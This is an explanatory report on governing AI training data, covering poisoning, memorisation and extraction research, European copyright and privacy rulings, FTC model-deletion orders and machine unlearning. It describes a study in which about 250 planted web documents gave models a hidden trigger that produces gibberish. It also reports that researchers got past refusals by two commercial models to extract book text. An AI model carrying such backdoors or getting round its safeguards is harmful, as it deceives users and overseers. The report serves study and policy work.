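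Canary tokens are unique strings of characters that a publisher hides in a document to mark it. The publisher of hazardous laboratory instructions, for example, would register a string with a regulator, who would privately tell developers to scan their corpora and drop any document that contained it. The scan would miss the instructions if someone copied them without the string or translated them. A list of the strings would also help people find the dangerous documents, so the regulator would have to trust every developer that received it.

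Under mandatory filtering, developers would run classifiers over a corpus and remove harmful material before training. A government agency would set the criteria and auditors would check the results. Most of the filtering has to be automated because, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out, people cannot review billions or trillions of data points by hand. It is also unclear what to remove, since a model that has never seen racist text may be bad at recognising it. And a document that one developer filters out stays on the web, where a less careful developer can use it.

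Dataset reporting would go much further than the EU's public summary by requiring developers above a certain size, and the companies that sell them data, to disclose their datasets to a government auditor. The auditor could search the files for pirated books or stolen records, but it would need expert staff, and its copy would be another target for thieves. A developer could also report one dataset and train on another. Researchers are working on ways to prove which data went into a model, but Hausenloy and colleagues describe these as still emerging.

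Stronger security would mean protecting training data as developers already protect model weights, with encryption, limited access and audits. Someone who stole the data could train a model of similar performance if they could also pay for the computing power. Security helps with private datasets but not with public web pages. It cannot fully protect private datasets either, because attackers can recover some training passages by querying the finished model. Hausenloy and colleagues know of few, if any, established defences against this.

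Lastly, data vendors would have to verify the identity of their larger customers and keep records of sales, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could then see who had bought a sensitive dataset. The requirement would not cover free downloads or data that a developer generates with its own models, and an approved customer could still pass on a copy.

Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce the measures in stages, starting with canary tokens, then reporting and customer checks, and would make filtering and security compulsory only if necessary. Putting security last seems a mistake, because governments can tighten reporting rules later but cannot recall a stolen dataset.

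### Planted documents

Developers also need records to protect the integrity of their models. Strangers can edit many of the websites that crawlers copy, so an attacker can try to poison a corpus by planting text that teaches the model some hidden behaviour.

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how many planted documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Planting 250 documents worked at every size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Planting 100 did not work reliably.

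Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The poisoned models produced gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the researchers did not know whether the pattern would hold for more dangerous behaviour or for the leading models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. Still, the experiment suggests that making a corpus bigger does not make it safe from poisoning.

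Filters may miss a few hundred planted documents among hundreds of millions, so a developer may discover the problem only after the model starts to misbehave. Engineers then need to find the documents, the site they came from, and every other model trained on them. For this they need a record of each file's source and collection date, its digital fingerprint, the filters it passed through, and the training runs that used it. A fingerprint shows whether someone changed a file after the company recorded it, but not whether the page was clean when the crawler fetched it. To check that, engineers can compare dated copies of the page, so they need old versions of the files as well as the records.

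Companies can make staff keep such records by refusing undocumented data. In 2021 Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet describing what it contains, how its makers collected and processed it, and what it is suitable for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies admit a training dataset to their internal registry only if it has a datasheet.

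The public summaries are little help in tracing planted text. Someone who learned that a website had carried poisoned pages could not tell from OpenAI's summary whether GPT-6 Astra had trained on them. A full list of domains would help, but would also show attackers which small, poorly guarded sites were worth tampering with. For tracing, it is enough that the developer and an auditor can open the detailed record.

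## Whether a model contains its training data: GEMA v. OpenAI, Getty v. Stability AI and the privacy regulators

*Bartz* and the disclosure laws concern the training corpus. Whether similar rules apply to the model weights depends on whether the weights contain any of that corpus. If they do, a company that copies its weights to a new data centre may also be copying novels and people's home addresses. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on this question in copyright cases, a week apart. European privacy regulators have disagreed since 2024 about whether weights contain personal data.

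### Memorisation and extraction

A language model writes by giving a probability to every token that could come next, picking one, and repeating the process. The weights determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to make the text of the corpus more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and style from most passages but has practically no chance of repeating them. Training makes some passages, however, so likely that the model can write them out.

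Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, distinguish memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised particular training data if someone could reconstruct that data by examining the model in any way. Extraction means getting the data out through the model's outputs. Extracting a long passage therefore shows that the model has memorised it, but failing to extract a passage does not show that the model hasn't memorised it.

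The usual test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Early studies had the model choose the likeliest token at each step and recorded success or failure. Hayes and colleagues later replaced the yes or no with a probability:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first correct token after the prompt, *p*₂ is its probability for the second, given the prompt and the first, and so on. Since *p* is a product of 50 numbers below one, it is normally very small. A model that gives every correct token a 90% chance reproduces the passage only about once in 200 attempts. To reproduce it half the time, the model needs an average of about 0.986 per token, which is the fiftieth root of 0.5. Researchers can find *p* by feeding the real passage through the model once and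 reading off the probability of each token, instead of running the prompt thousands of times.

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted passages of training data from OpenAI's GPT-2, including people's names and telephone numbers, and in 2023 Nasr and colleagues did the same with an early version of ChatGPT. Other studies found that larger models memorise more and that longer prompts extract more of what they memorised. Most of this work reported averages over a whole corpus. These averages are low, and AI companies have cited them in court to argue that memorisation is a rare bug.

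### Tests on books

Copyright suits are about particular works, so Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation book by book. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. In each book they computed *p* for 100-token passages starting every ten characters, which produced some 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one exact reproduction in about a thousand attempts.

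Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows, for three models trained on Books3, how much of two other books lies in passages that the model would complete exactly with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

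| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
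| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Given only the first few words of the opening chapter, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out a near-perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel. The same method would have given Kadrey almost no evidence that the model had memorised his work. Most of the 200 books were closer to his than to J.K. Rowling's in how much the model had memorised, and such large differences will make it harder for authors to sue as a group over memorisation.

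A fluent model might also produce the right words by chance. To check, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on novels published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, and on Microsoft's Phi-4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. Apart from copyright notices and widely quoted lines such as Bible verses, no passage reached the threshold. In one of the 2025 novels, the highest probability was 13 orders of magnitude below it.

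The results probably understate memorisation because they count only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts continuations that differ slightly from the original. In one of its examples, the exact wording had a probability of zero, but versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of about 86%.

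Outsiders usually cannot compute *p* for commercial models, because the companies do not disclose the token probabilities. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues instead prompted four such models with the opening of a book, kept asking for more, and measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly exact stretches. For the same *Harry Potter* novel, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, which the researchers had to do for Claude and GPT-4.1 after both initially refused.

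These are the best results for one very famous book. Most runs on the eleven copyrighted books in the study recovered 10% or less. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. Still, the results weaken an assumption behind Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, that filters kept infringing text from Claude's users. Few people would read a novel this way, but a determined user could get past the safeguards on at least one Claude model.

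### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for Germany's songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them almost word for word when GEMA asked simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics or chorus were, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. OpenAI replied that its models hold statistical patterns, not texts, and that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to write.

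The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It first had to decide whether the models contained the lyrics. According to the headnotes of its decision, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish this by comparing the original with the model's output from a simple prompt. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and GEMA did not have to show which weights held them.

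The court then had to decide whether lyrics in this form were a copy. German law requires a copy to have a physical form and to be perceptible at least indirectly. Stored weights have a physical form, and anyone who prompts the model can read the lyrics. PwC's *LG München*, which reprints the court's account, adds that EU law covers reproduction in any manner and form, so it did not matter that the weights record the words only as probabilities. On this reasoning, weights are rather like a compressed music file, which is a copy of the song even though nobody can hear it without a player.

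OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court accepted that this covers the copies made in assembling a training corpus, but not memorisation during training. The distinction makes sense if the exception is for learning about texts, since a model that can reproduce a lyric has kept the text itself. But it is hard on developers because they cannot tell in advance which texts a model will memorise.

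The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the infringing outputs. It awarded damages and ordered the company to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The company says the ruling misunderstands the technology because models do not store copies of their training data that anyone can call up, as Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports. This fairly describes most training text, but it does not explain how ChatGPT could recite the songs.

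German scholars disagree about the ruling. In a lecture on the case, law professor Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's weights do not represent any particular work. Peukert has a point, since each weight contributes to everything the model writes and nobody can isolate the part that is a song. The court reasoned that a copy need not be stored in one place if the model can reliably produce the work.

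The same judges extended the ruling to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's suit against Suno, whose service generates songs. GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and Suno returned recognisable versions of six hits, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno blamed the elaborate prompts, but the court disagreed because they had not specified melody, harmony or rhythm, according to the court's press release, republished by the software firm DATEV. It found that two of Suno's models, stored on servers in Germany, contained the music.

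Suno had trained its models in the United States. The Munich court decided that it could rule on that copying too, applied American law, and held that the copying was not fair use. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because little or none of the training text in those cases had reached users. Its order, in LG München I (2026), forbids Suno to copy the songs in the United States for training, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court's reading of fair use does not bind American judges, and the ruling is not final.

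### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of scraping 12 million of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. By the end of a three-week trial in London in June 2025, Getty had dropped its two most direct copyright claims. The first was about copying during training. English copyright law covers only acts in the United Kingdom, and Stability's witnesses testified, fairly convincingly, that all the training took place on servers abroad. The second was about the images that Stable Diffusion generated, and Getty dropped it after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question.

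Stability kept few records of its training, which made it hard for Getty to work out what had happened where, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. Getty also failed to follow up new leads properly, so it could not ask the judge to hold the gaps in the records against Stability. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup did hold similar gaps against Anthropic. The outcomes differed partly because Anthropic had to prove a defence, while Getty had to prove a claim.

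This left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing pirated DVDs. Getty argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by distributing the model in Britain, because making its weights there would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She held that the model was not an infringing copy because it does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)" (quoted in Castanet, *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*). Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over generated images that carried its watermark.

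Smith later let Getty appeal, writing in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that the appeal had a real prospect of success and concerned a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty argues an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. Getty was due to put this argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal will not settle whether training in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty withdrew that claim. Mondaq notes that Smith had wording added to her order to make clear that the court had not ruled on it.

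### Where the two judgments conflict

The judgments conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA produced outputs that matched particular songs and argued that the models contained those songs. Getty's remaining claim was about how Stability had made the weights and did not depend on their containing any photograph. The Munich court could therefore weigh evidence of memorisation for each song, while Smith was ruling on the model as a whole.

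Her statement that the model has never stored a work is nevertheless technically too sweeping. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues recovered a small number of training images from Stable Diffusion, mostly ones that appeared many times in its corpus. The evidence from Cooper and colleagues also supports the Munich court's approach of asking whether a particular model contains a particular work. Llama 3.1 70B contains *1984* in any sense that matters to a reader, but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*.

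Getty's argument on appeal is broader than the theory that won in Munich. If it succeeds, weights could infringe copyright in Britain because their maker copied protected works to produce them, even if the model memorised nothing. A developer can respond to the Munich ruling by reducing memorisation, for example by removing duplicate texts from the corpus. Under Getty's theory this would not help, and the developer would need a licence or another legal justification for the training.

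### Personal data in the weights

Copyright disputes are usually about long passages, but a single address can be personal data. Short facts are much easier to reproduce: if each correct token has a 90% chance, a model completes a ten-token address about 35% of the time, against 0.5% for a 50-token passage. Short facts are also easier to guess. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a policy brief from Stanford University, point out that a model may produce a correct personal detail by inference from other data. To distinguish memorization from inference, a tester could check whether the model assigns a much higher probability to someone's real telephone number than to invented ones.

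Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and converts it into mathematical relationships between them. The paper concluded that storing a model does not count as processing personal data under the GDPR, and that people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. It also concluded that unlawful training does not by itself make it unlawful to use the resulting model.

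The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a different view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training corpus directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

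The developer must be able to document its claim that a model is anonymous. Under the opinion, later use of a model may also be unlawful if the developer trained it unlawfully and it still contains personal data. A company that deploys someone else's model should therefore make appropriate checks on how it was developed. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation unless the company processes new personal data through it.

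The extraction research makes Hamburg's general claim hard to defend. A model that reliably completes a sentence with someone's address discloses it as effectively as a database would, even though the weights have no row for each person. Hamburg's claim is more plausible for the many people who appear in a corpus once or twice and whom the model cannot describe. The Board's test can accommodate both cases, but the outcome is uncertain because regulators have to decide how unlikely disclosure must be. King and Saade note that it remains unclear exactly how developers must keep a model anonymous when its corpus contains personal data.

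Whether a model passes the Board's test may also depend on who holds its weights. A user of a commercial chatbot can only send prompts, and the company can filter the answers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can compute the probability of any sentence and run the model without filters. A model could thus plausibly count as anonymous while it stays on its developer's servers, but not after the developer publishes it or someone steals it.

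King and Saade make the more fundamental criticism that current methods of building these models are incompatible with the GDPR's principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation, the second of which allows an organisation to collect only the data it needs. A developer that copies much of the public web for a model with no fixed use can hardly claim to have limited its purpose or its data in the ordinary sense. But they also acknowledge that EU regulators accept "legitimate interest" as a possible legal basis for training, which requires a company to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. The GDPR therefore fits these models poorly but does not forbid them, and much depends on what regulators require in return, such as filtering personal data out of the corpus before training.

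In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information would not be personal data for a company merely because someone else could identify the person it describes. A firm that ran a downloaded model and had no realistic means of extracting anyone's details could then have argued that the weights were not personal data in its hands, even if they were in the developer's. King and Saade called the future of this change uncertain in April 2026, and the member states left it out of their negotiating position in October. The Commission's proposal would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI, subject to safeguards.

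### Duties that attach to the weights

The table compares the main GDPR duties of a developer whose model contains personal data with those of one whose model does not.

| Duty | Weights contain personal data | Weights do not |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tell people who ask what the model holds about them | Search the corpus and the logs only |
| Erasure | Remove the person's data from the model, unless an exception applies | Delete it from the corpus and the logs |
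| Transfer | Use an approved legal mechanism before sending weights outside the EU | No data protection limit on moving weights |
| Security | Protect weights as personal data and report a theft to the regulator, normally within 72 hours | Protect weights as a trade secret |

A developer cannot fully answer a request for access to the personal data a model has memorised, because it can find memorised text only by testing for it. It could ask the requester for details of concern, such as an old address, and measure how readily the model completes them. The reply would cover only those details, and the requester would have to disclose them to the developer again to get it.

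Erasure is harder still, because the developer would have to retrain the model or try machine unlearning. Some researchers see blocking the output as a practical alternative. But the company must then keep the data it is trying to suppress, as King and Saade warn. A filter against reciting books has the same problem, though a list of telephone numbers is smaller than a corpus and easier to guard.

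After a theft of model weights, the developer might not know whose details the thief could extract. If the breach poses a high risk to people but contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort, the GDPR lets the developer make a public announcement instead. If the weights held no personal data, the developer would have no GDPR duty to report the theft, even though a thief could use the model for other kinds of harm.

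The transfer rules fit open-weight models poorly, because a developer in Europe that posts weights for anyone to download cannot sign a contract with every recipient abroad. Each European company that downloads the weights would also need its own legal basis for storing any personal data they contain. Under Hamburg's view, these companies would not have to consider this until they put personal data into the model or got some out.

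Copyright imposes separate duties. Under the Munich ruling, every copy of the weights on a German server, including backups, is also a copy of the lyrics. Moving the weights abroad would not make it lawful to show the lyrics to users in Germany. The developer would have to buy a licence or stop the model from memorising the lyrics.

A developer can prepare for either outcome by testing its weights before release, using samples of personal data and well-known protected works from its corpus, and recording the method and date of each test. It would then have evidence for the Board's test and could answer a claim like GEMA's song by song. It should repeat the tests for as long as it keeps the weights, because extraction methods improve. In 2026, the study of near-verbatim extraction found passages in Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, that exact matching had missed.

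## Removing data from a trained model: deletion orders, retraining and unlearning

Deleting a training corpus does not delete the models trained on it, so since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has sometimes ordered companies to destroy their models along with the data. A developer that wants to keep its model can instead retrain it without the disputed data or try machine unlearning. Retraining is reliable but very expensive, while unlearning methods are cheaper but often leave the data recoverable.

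### The FTC's model deletion orders

The FTC issued its first model deletion order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceived Facebook users to collect their data. The order required the company to destroy any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from this data (Wilf-Townsend, *The Deletion Remedy*, 2025). Later orders used similar wording.

Everalbum offered a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users, who could not turn it off, and had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them. Everalbum also used customers' photos to develop face recognition software, which it sold to businesses as Ever AI and later Paravision, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. Under the 2021 order, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated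 their accounts. It also had to delete all face recognition models developed with Ever users' photos or videos, whether or not those users had left, according to an FTC blog post.

In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled an FTC case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The companies had collected children's names, birth dates and health information without parents' permission. CBS News reports that until late 2019, users could sign up simply by stating that they were over 13 or were a parent registering a child. The FTC required the companies to delete the data they had illegally collected from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

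Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. It never assessed the system's accuracy, and staff recorded thousands of false matches, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition*. An FTC order that took effect in 2024 banned the company from using face recognition for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct its suppliers to do the same. The order probably had little effect on Rite Aid's operations, because the company said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*.

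The harm in the Rite Aid case came mainly from how the company used the system. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes such cases from those in which a developer obtained its data unlawfully, and argues that deletion is often an inappropriate remedy for them. The five-year ban would have stopped Rite Aid's false alerts without deletion.

The FTC relied largely on the companies to show they had complied. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement and report on its compliance after a year. The FTC agreed to publish the report after a privacy group asked for it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. EPIC notes that Rite Aid also had to commission independent assessments, but these dealt with its data security programme. An assessor can confirm that a company has stopped running a model,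 but it is much harder to show that nobody has kept a copy.

### Whether such an order could reach a language model

No regulator or court appears to have ordered a company to destroy a large language model. The New York Times, in its copyright suit against OpenAI, has asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work. American copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced" (quoted in *Deletion is not infringement*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). A model that reproduces newspaper stories could plausibly fall under this wording, but a judge would not have to order its destruction.

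The Munich rulings for GEMA come closest. Besides banning copying of the songs, the court ordered Suno to disclose the scale of its use and held it liable for damages, according to Conventus Law (2026). Suno could comply by buying a licence or replacing the models, without destroying every copy. A court can also forbid someone to use a tool. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, an American court temporarily barred a former employee and his new company from using AI tools built with the employer's information. In July 2026 a magistrate judge found that they had broken the order by letting their AI agents keep running (Faegre Drinker, *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions*, 2026). Unlike destroying a tool's only copy, a ban on its use can be reversed if the defendant wins.

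The FTC is now less likely to order deletion. In January 2024, the law firm Mintz quoted an agency official who called deletion a "significant part" of the FTC's approach to AI. In December 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against the generative AI company Rytr because it considered the case a burden on innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). The order had not required Rytr to delete a model, but the decision shows how the agency's priorities have changed. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called data and algorithm deletion "the more extreme measures" but said that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

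On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014 OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company that OkCupid's founders had invested in. The settlement required neither payment nor deletion. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos, and told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The certification came 12 years after Clarifai received the photos, and the company did not say how long it had used the models.

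### Proportionality

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's formula a "no bad bytes" rule because a company must destroy a model if any part of its corpus was unlawful. One misused 500-word blog post could be enough to require destroying a leading language model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. He estimates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4. If training on Shakespeare were unlawful, the rule would require destroying GPT-4 even though almost none of its value came from the violation.

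Deletion orders are also called "algorithmic disgorgement", but Wilf-Townsend argues that they can go further than traditional disgorgement, which covers only the profits attributable to the wrong. A deletion order can take everything. This also gives claimants too much power in settlement talks, because a company that depends on one model may pay far more than a claim is worth to avoid losing it. His earlier paper, *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), names the New York Times suit as a case where deletion would probably be disproportionate.

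Supporters of the remedy value its severity. A large company can treat a fine as a business expense, and if it has to delete only the data, it keeps the product it built from them. Victims of privacy violations also often struggle to prove a financial loss, so a judge may award them little or nothing. A deletion order doesn't require anyone to value the harm in money.

Wilf-Townsend would keep model deletion as a remedy but have courts first estimate how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Cambridge Analytica's models probably got most of their value from such data, so destroying them made sense. Where the share is small, a judge could still order deletion if the developer had knowingly broken the law, or if the model continued to cause serious harm that no milder order could stop. He compares an innocent developer to a landowner who accidentally builds slightly over a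 neighbour's boundary. Courts usually let the building stand and make the owner pay.

This test works less well for a corpus copied from millions of people. Each author's contribution may be negligible even if the developer took most of the corpus unlawfully, so no single author's claim could justify deletion. Wilf-Townsend recognises the problem and suggests collective lawsuits, in which a court could consider everyone's interests together.

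Deletion would also hurt businesses that had built products on the model. The lawyer Eran Kahana, quoted by Andrews in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, warns that an AI supplier's customers may be "left with nothing" if the supplier has to destroy its model. A deletion order might achieve little if the weights have already been published. A court could make Meta delete its own copy of Llama, but not the copies other people had downloaded.

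### Retraining without the data

An exact unlearning method produces the model the developer would have had if it had never used the data, according to *ERASER* (2023). The simplest such method is to retrain from the start, but this is too expensive to repeat for every deletion request.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), an exact method that takes less computation than full retraining. The developer divides the corpus into equal shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information exchanged between models during training. When a user submits a question, every model answers and the system combines the answers, for example by majority vote.

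To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Dividing each shard into slices reduces the work further. The developer adds the slices to training one at a time and saves the weights before each addition. Retraining can then resume from the weights saved just before the slice that contained the record, so the developer has to retrain that model from the start only if the record was in the first slice.

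With 20 shards, one deletion affects one shard, or 5% of the training work. But suppose 50 people ask for deletion and their records are scattered at random. Each record has a 95% chance of missing any given shard, so the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5

The table compares this with a corpus divided into 1,000 shards, ignoring the savings from slicing.

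| Records to delete | Shards retrained, of 20 | Shards retrained, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (5%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 10 | 8.0 (40%) | 10 (1%) |
| 50 | 18.5 (92%) | 49 (5%) |
| 1,000 | 20 (100%) | 632 (63%) |

A developer that handled 50 requests together would do 92% of the work of ordinary retraining. If it handled them one at a time, it would retrain one shard for each request, which is the work of two and a half full training runs. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) identifies simultaneous requests as a major weakness of SISA. Deleting one person's data can cause the same problem. If 30 web pages naming that person were scattered randomly across the 20 shards, an average of 15.7 shards would need retraining.

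Using more shards reduces retraining but makes each model weaker, since it learns from less data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA preserves accuracy on simple tasks, but that complex tasks require additional techniques such as transfer learning, in which each model starts from one already trained on other data. The method remains exact only if that starting model was not trained on the disputed data either.

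SISA is also a poor fit for language models. Its inventors designed it for classification, where models can vote on a label. Voting doesn't suit every task, so *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) presents other ways to combine answers. The company could average the next-token probabilities of 20 language models, but it would have to run all 20 to generate each token. Researchers still study the method mainly on smaller systems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

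### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning alters the finished model instead of retraining it from scratch. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the passages the developer wants to remove, which makes the model less likely to produce them. On its own, this soon damages the model's other abilities, so developers usually combine it with more training on text they want to keep. Another approach trains the model to say it does not know the answer when asked about the removed material.

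Ideally, researchers would compare the altered model with one retrained without the data. This is too expensive for the largest models, so they set up smaller tests. For TOFU (2024), Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, trained models on questions and answers about them, and then tried to remove what the models had learned about some of them. Because the authors were fictional, the models could not have learned about them elsewhere. The researchers could also train a comparison model that had never seen the data about the removed authors.

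MUSE (2024), by Shi and colleagues, tests unlearning on news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. It checks whether the altered model still recites the text or answers questions about its contents, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the corpus (privacy leakage). Unlearning that goes too far can also fail this last test, because a passage stands out if the model assigns it a much lower probability than a model that never saw it would. MUSE also measures damage to the model's other abilities and the effect of large or repeated removals. Shi and colleagues found that the methods generally failed to prevent privacy leakage and often made the model worse.

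Passing such a test does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Companies often compress models by storing each weight less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The altered models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and compressing their weights to four bits each raised the figure to 83%. Unlearning had changed most weights so slightly that rounding often gave them the same values as before. A company could therefore pass an audit and then accidentally restore the data by compressing the model.

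Further training can also bring back unlearned knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models on loosely related public text. After training on general information about the *Harry Potter* series, a model could again reproduce passages from the books word for word.

The model might have learned some recovered facts from the new text. Deeb and Roger (2024) ruled this out by training altered models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the second set, so most of those facts must still have been in the weights. This is strong evidence that the methods they tested mainly made knowledge harder to reach.

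Other work points to more durable methods that cost more. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) showed that much of the unwanted knowledge does not pass to a new model trained on an altered model's outputs. One version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. That would still be very expensive for a leading model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the corpus before training, and the models resisted extensive later training on the subject. These experiments removed whole topics or skills. One person's address is a smaller target but may appear in many unexpected places.

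### Whether suppression is enough

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and stop the system from outputting the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) argues that lawyers and engineers often confuse this with removal. Neither guarantees the other. A filter can block a telephone number that the model still holds, and a model retrained without a page may still output a fact from it, because the fact was on other pages or the model can infer it.

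Suppressed data remains available to anyone who gets past the filter. Wilf-Townsend notes that filters and additional training tend to work only partially, especially against determined users. Suppression may also be legally irrelevant if the law prohibits the copy itself, as the Munich court held for song lyrics stored in weights.

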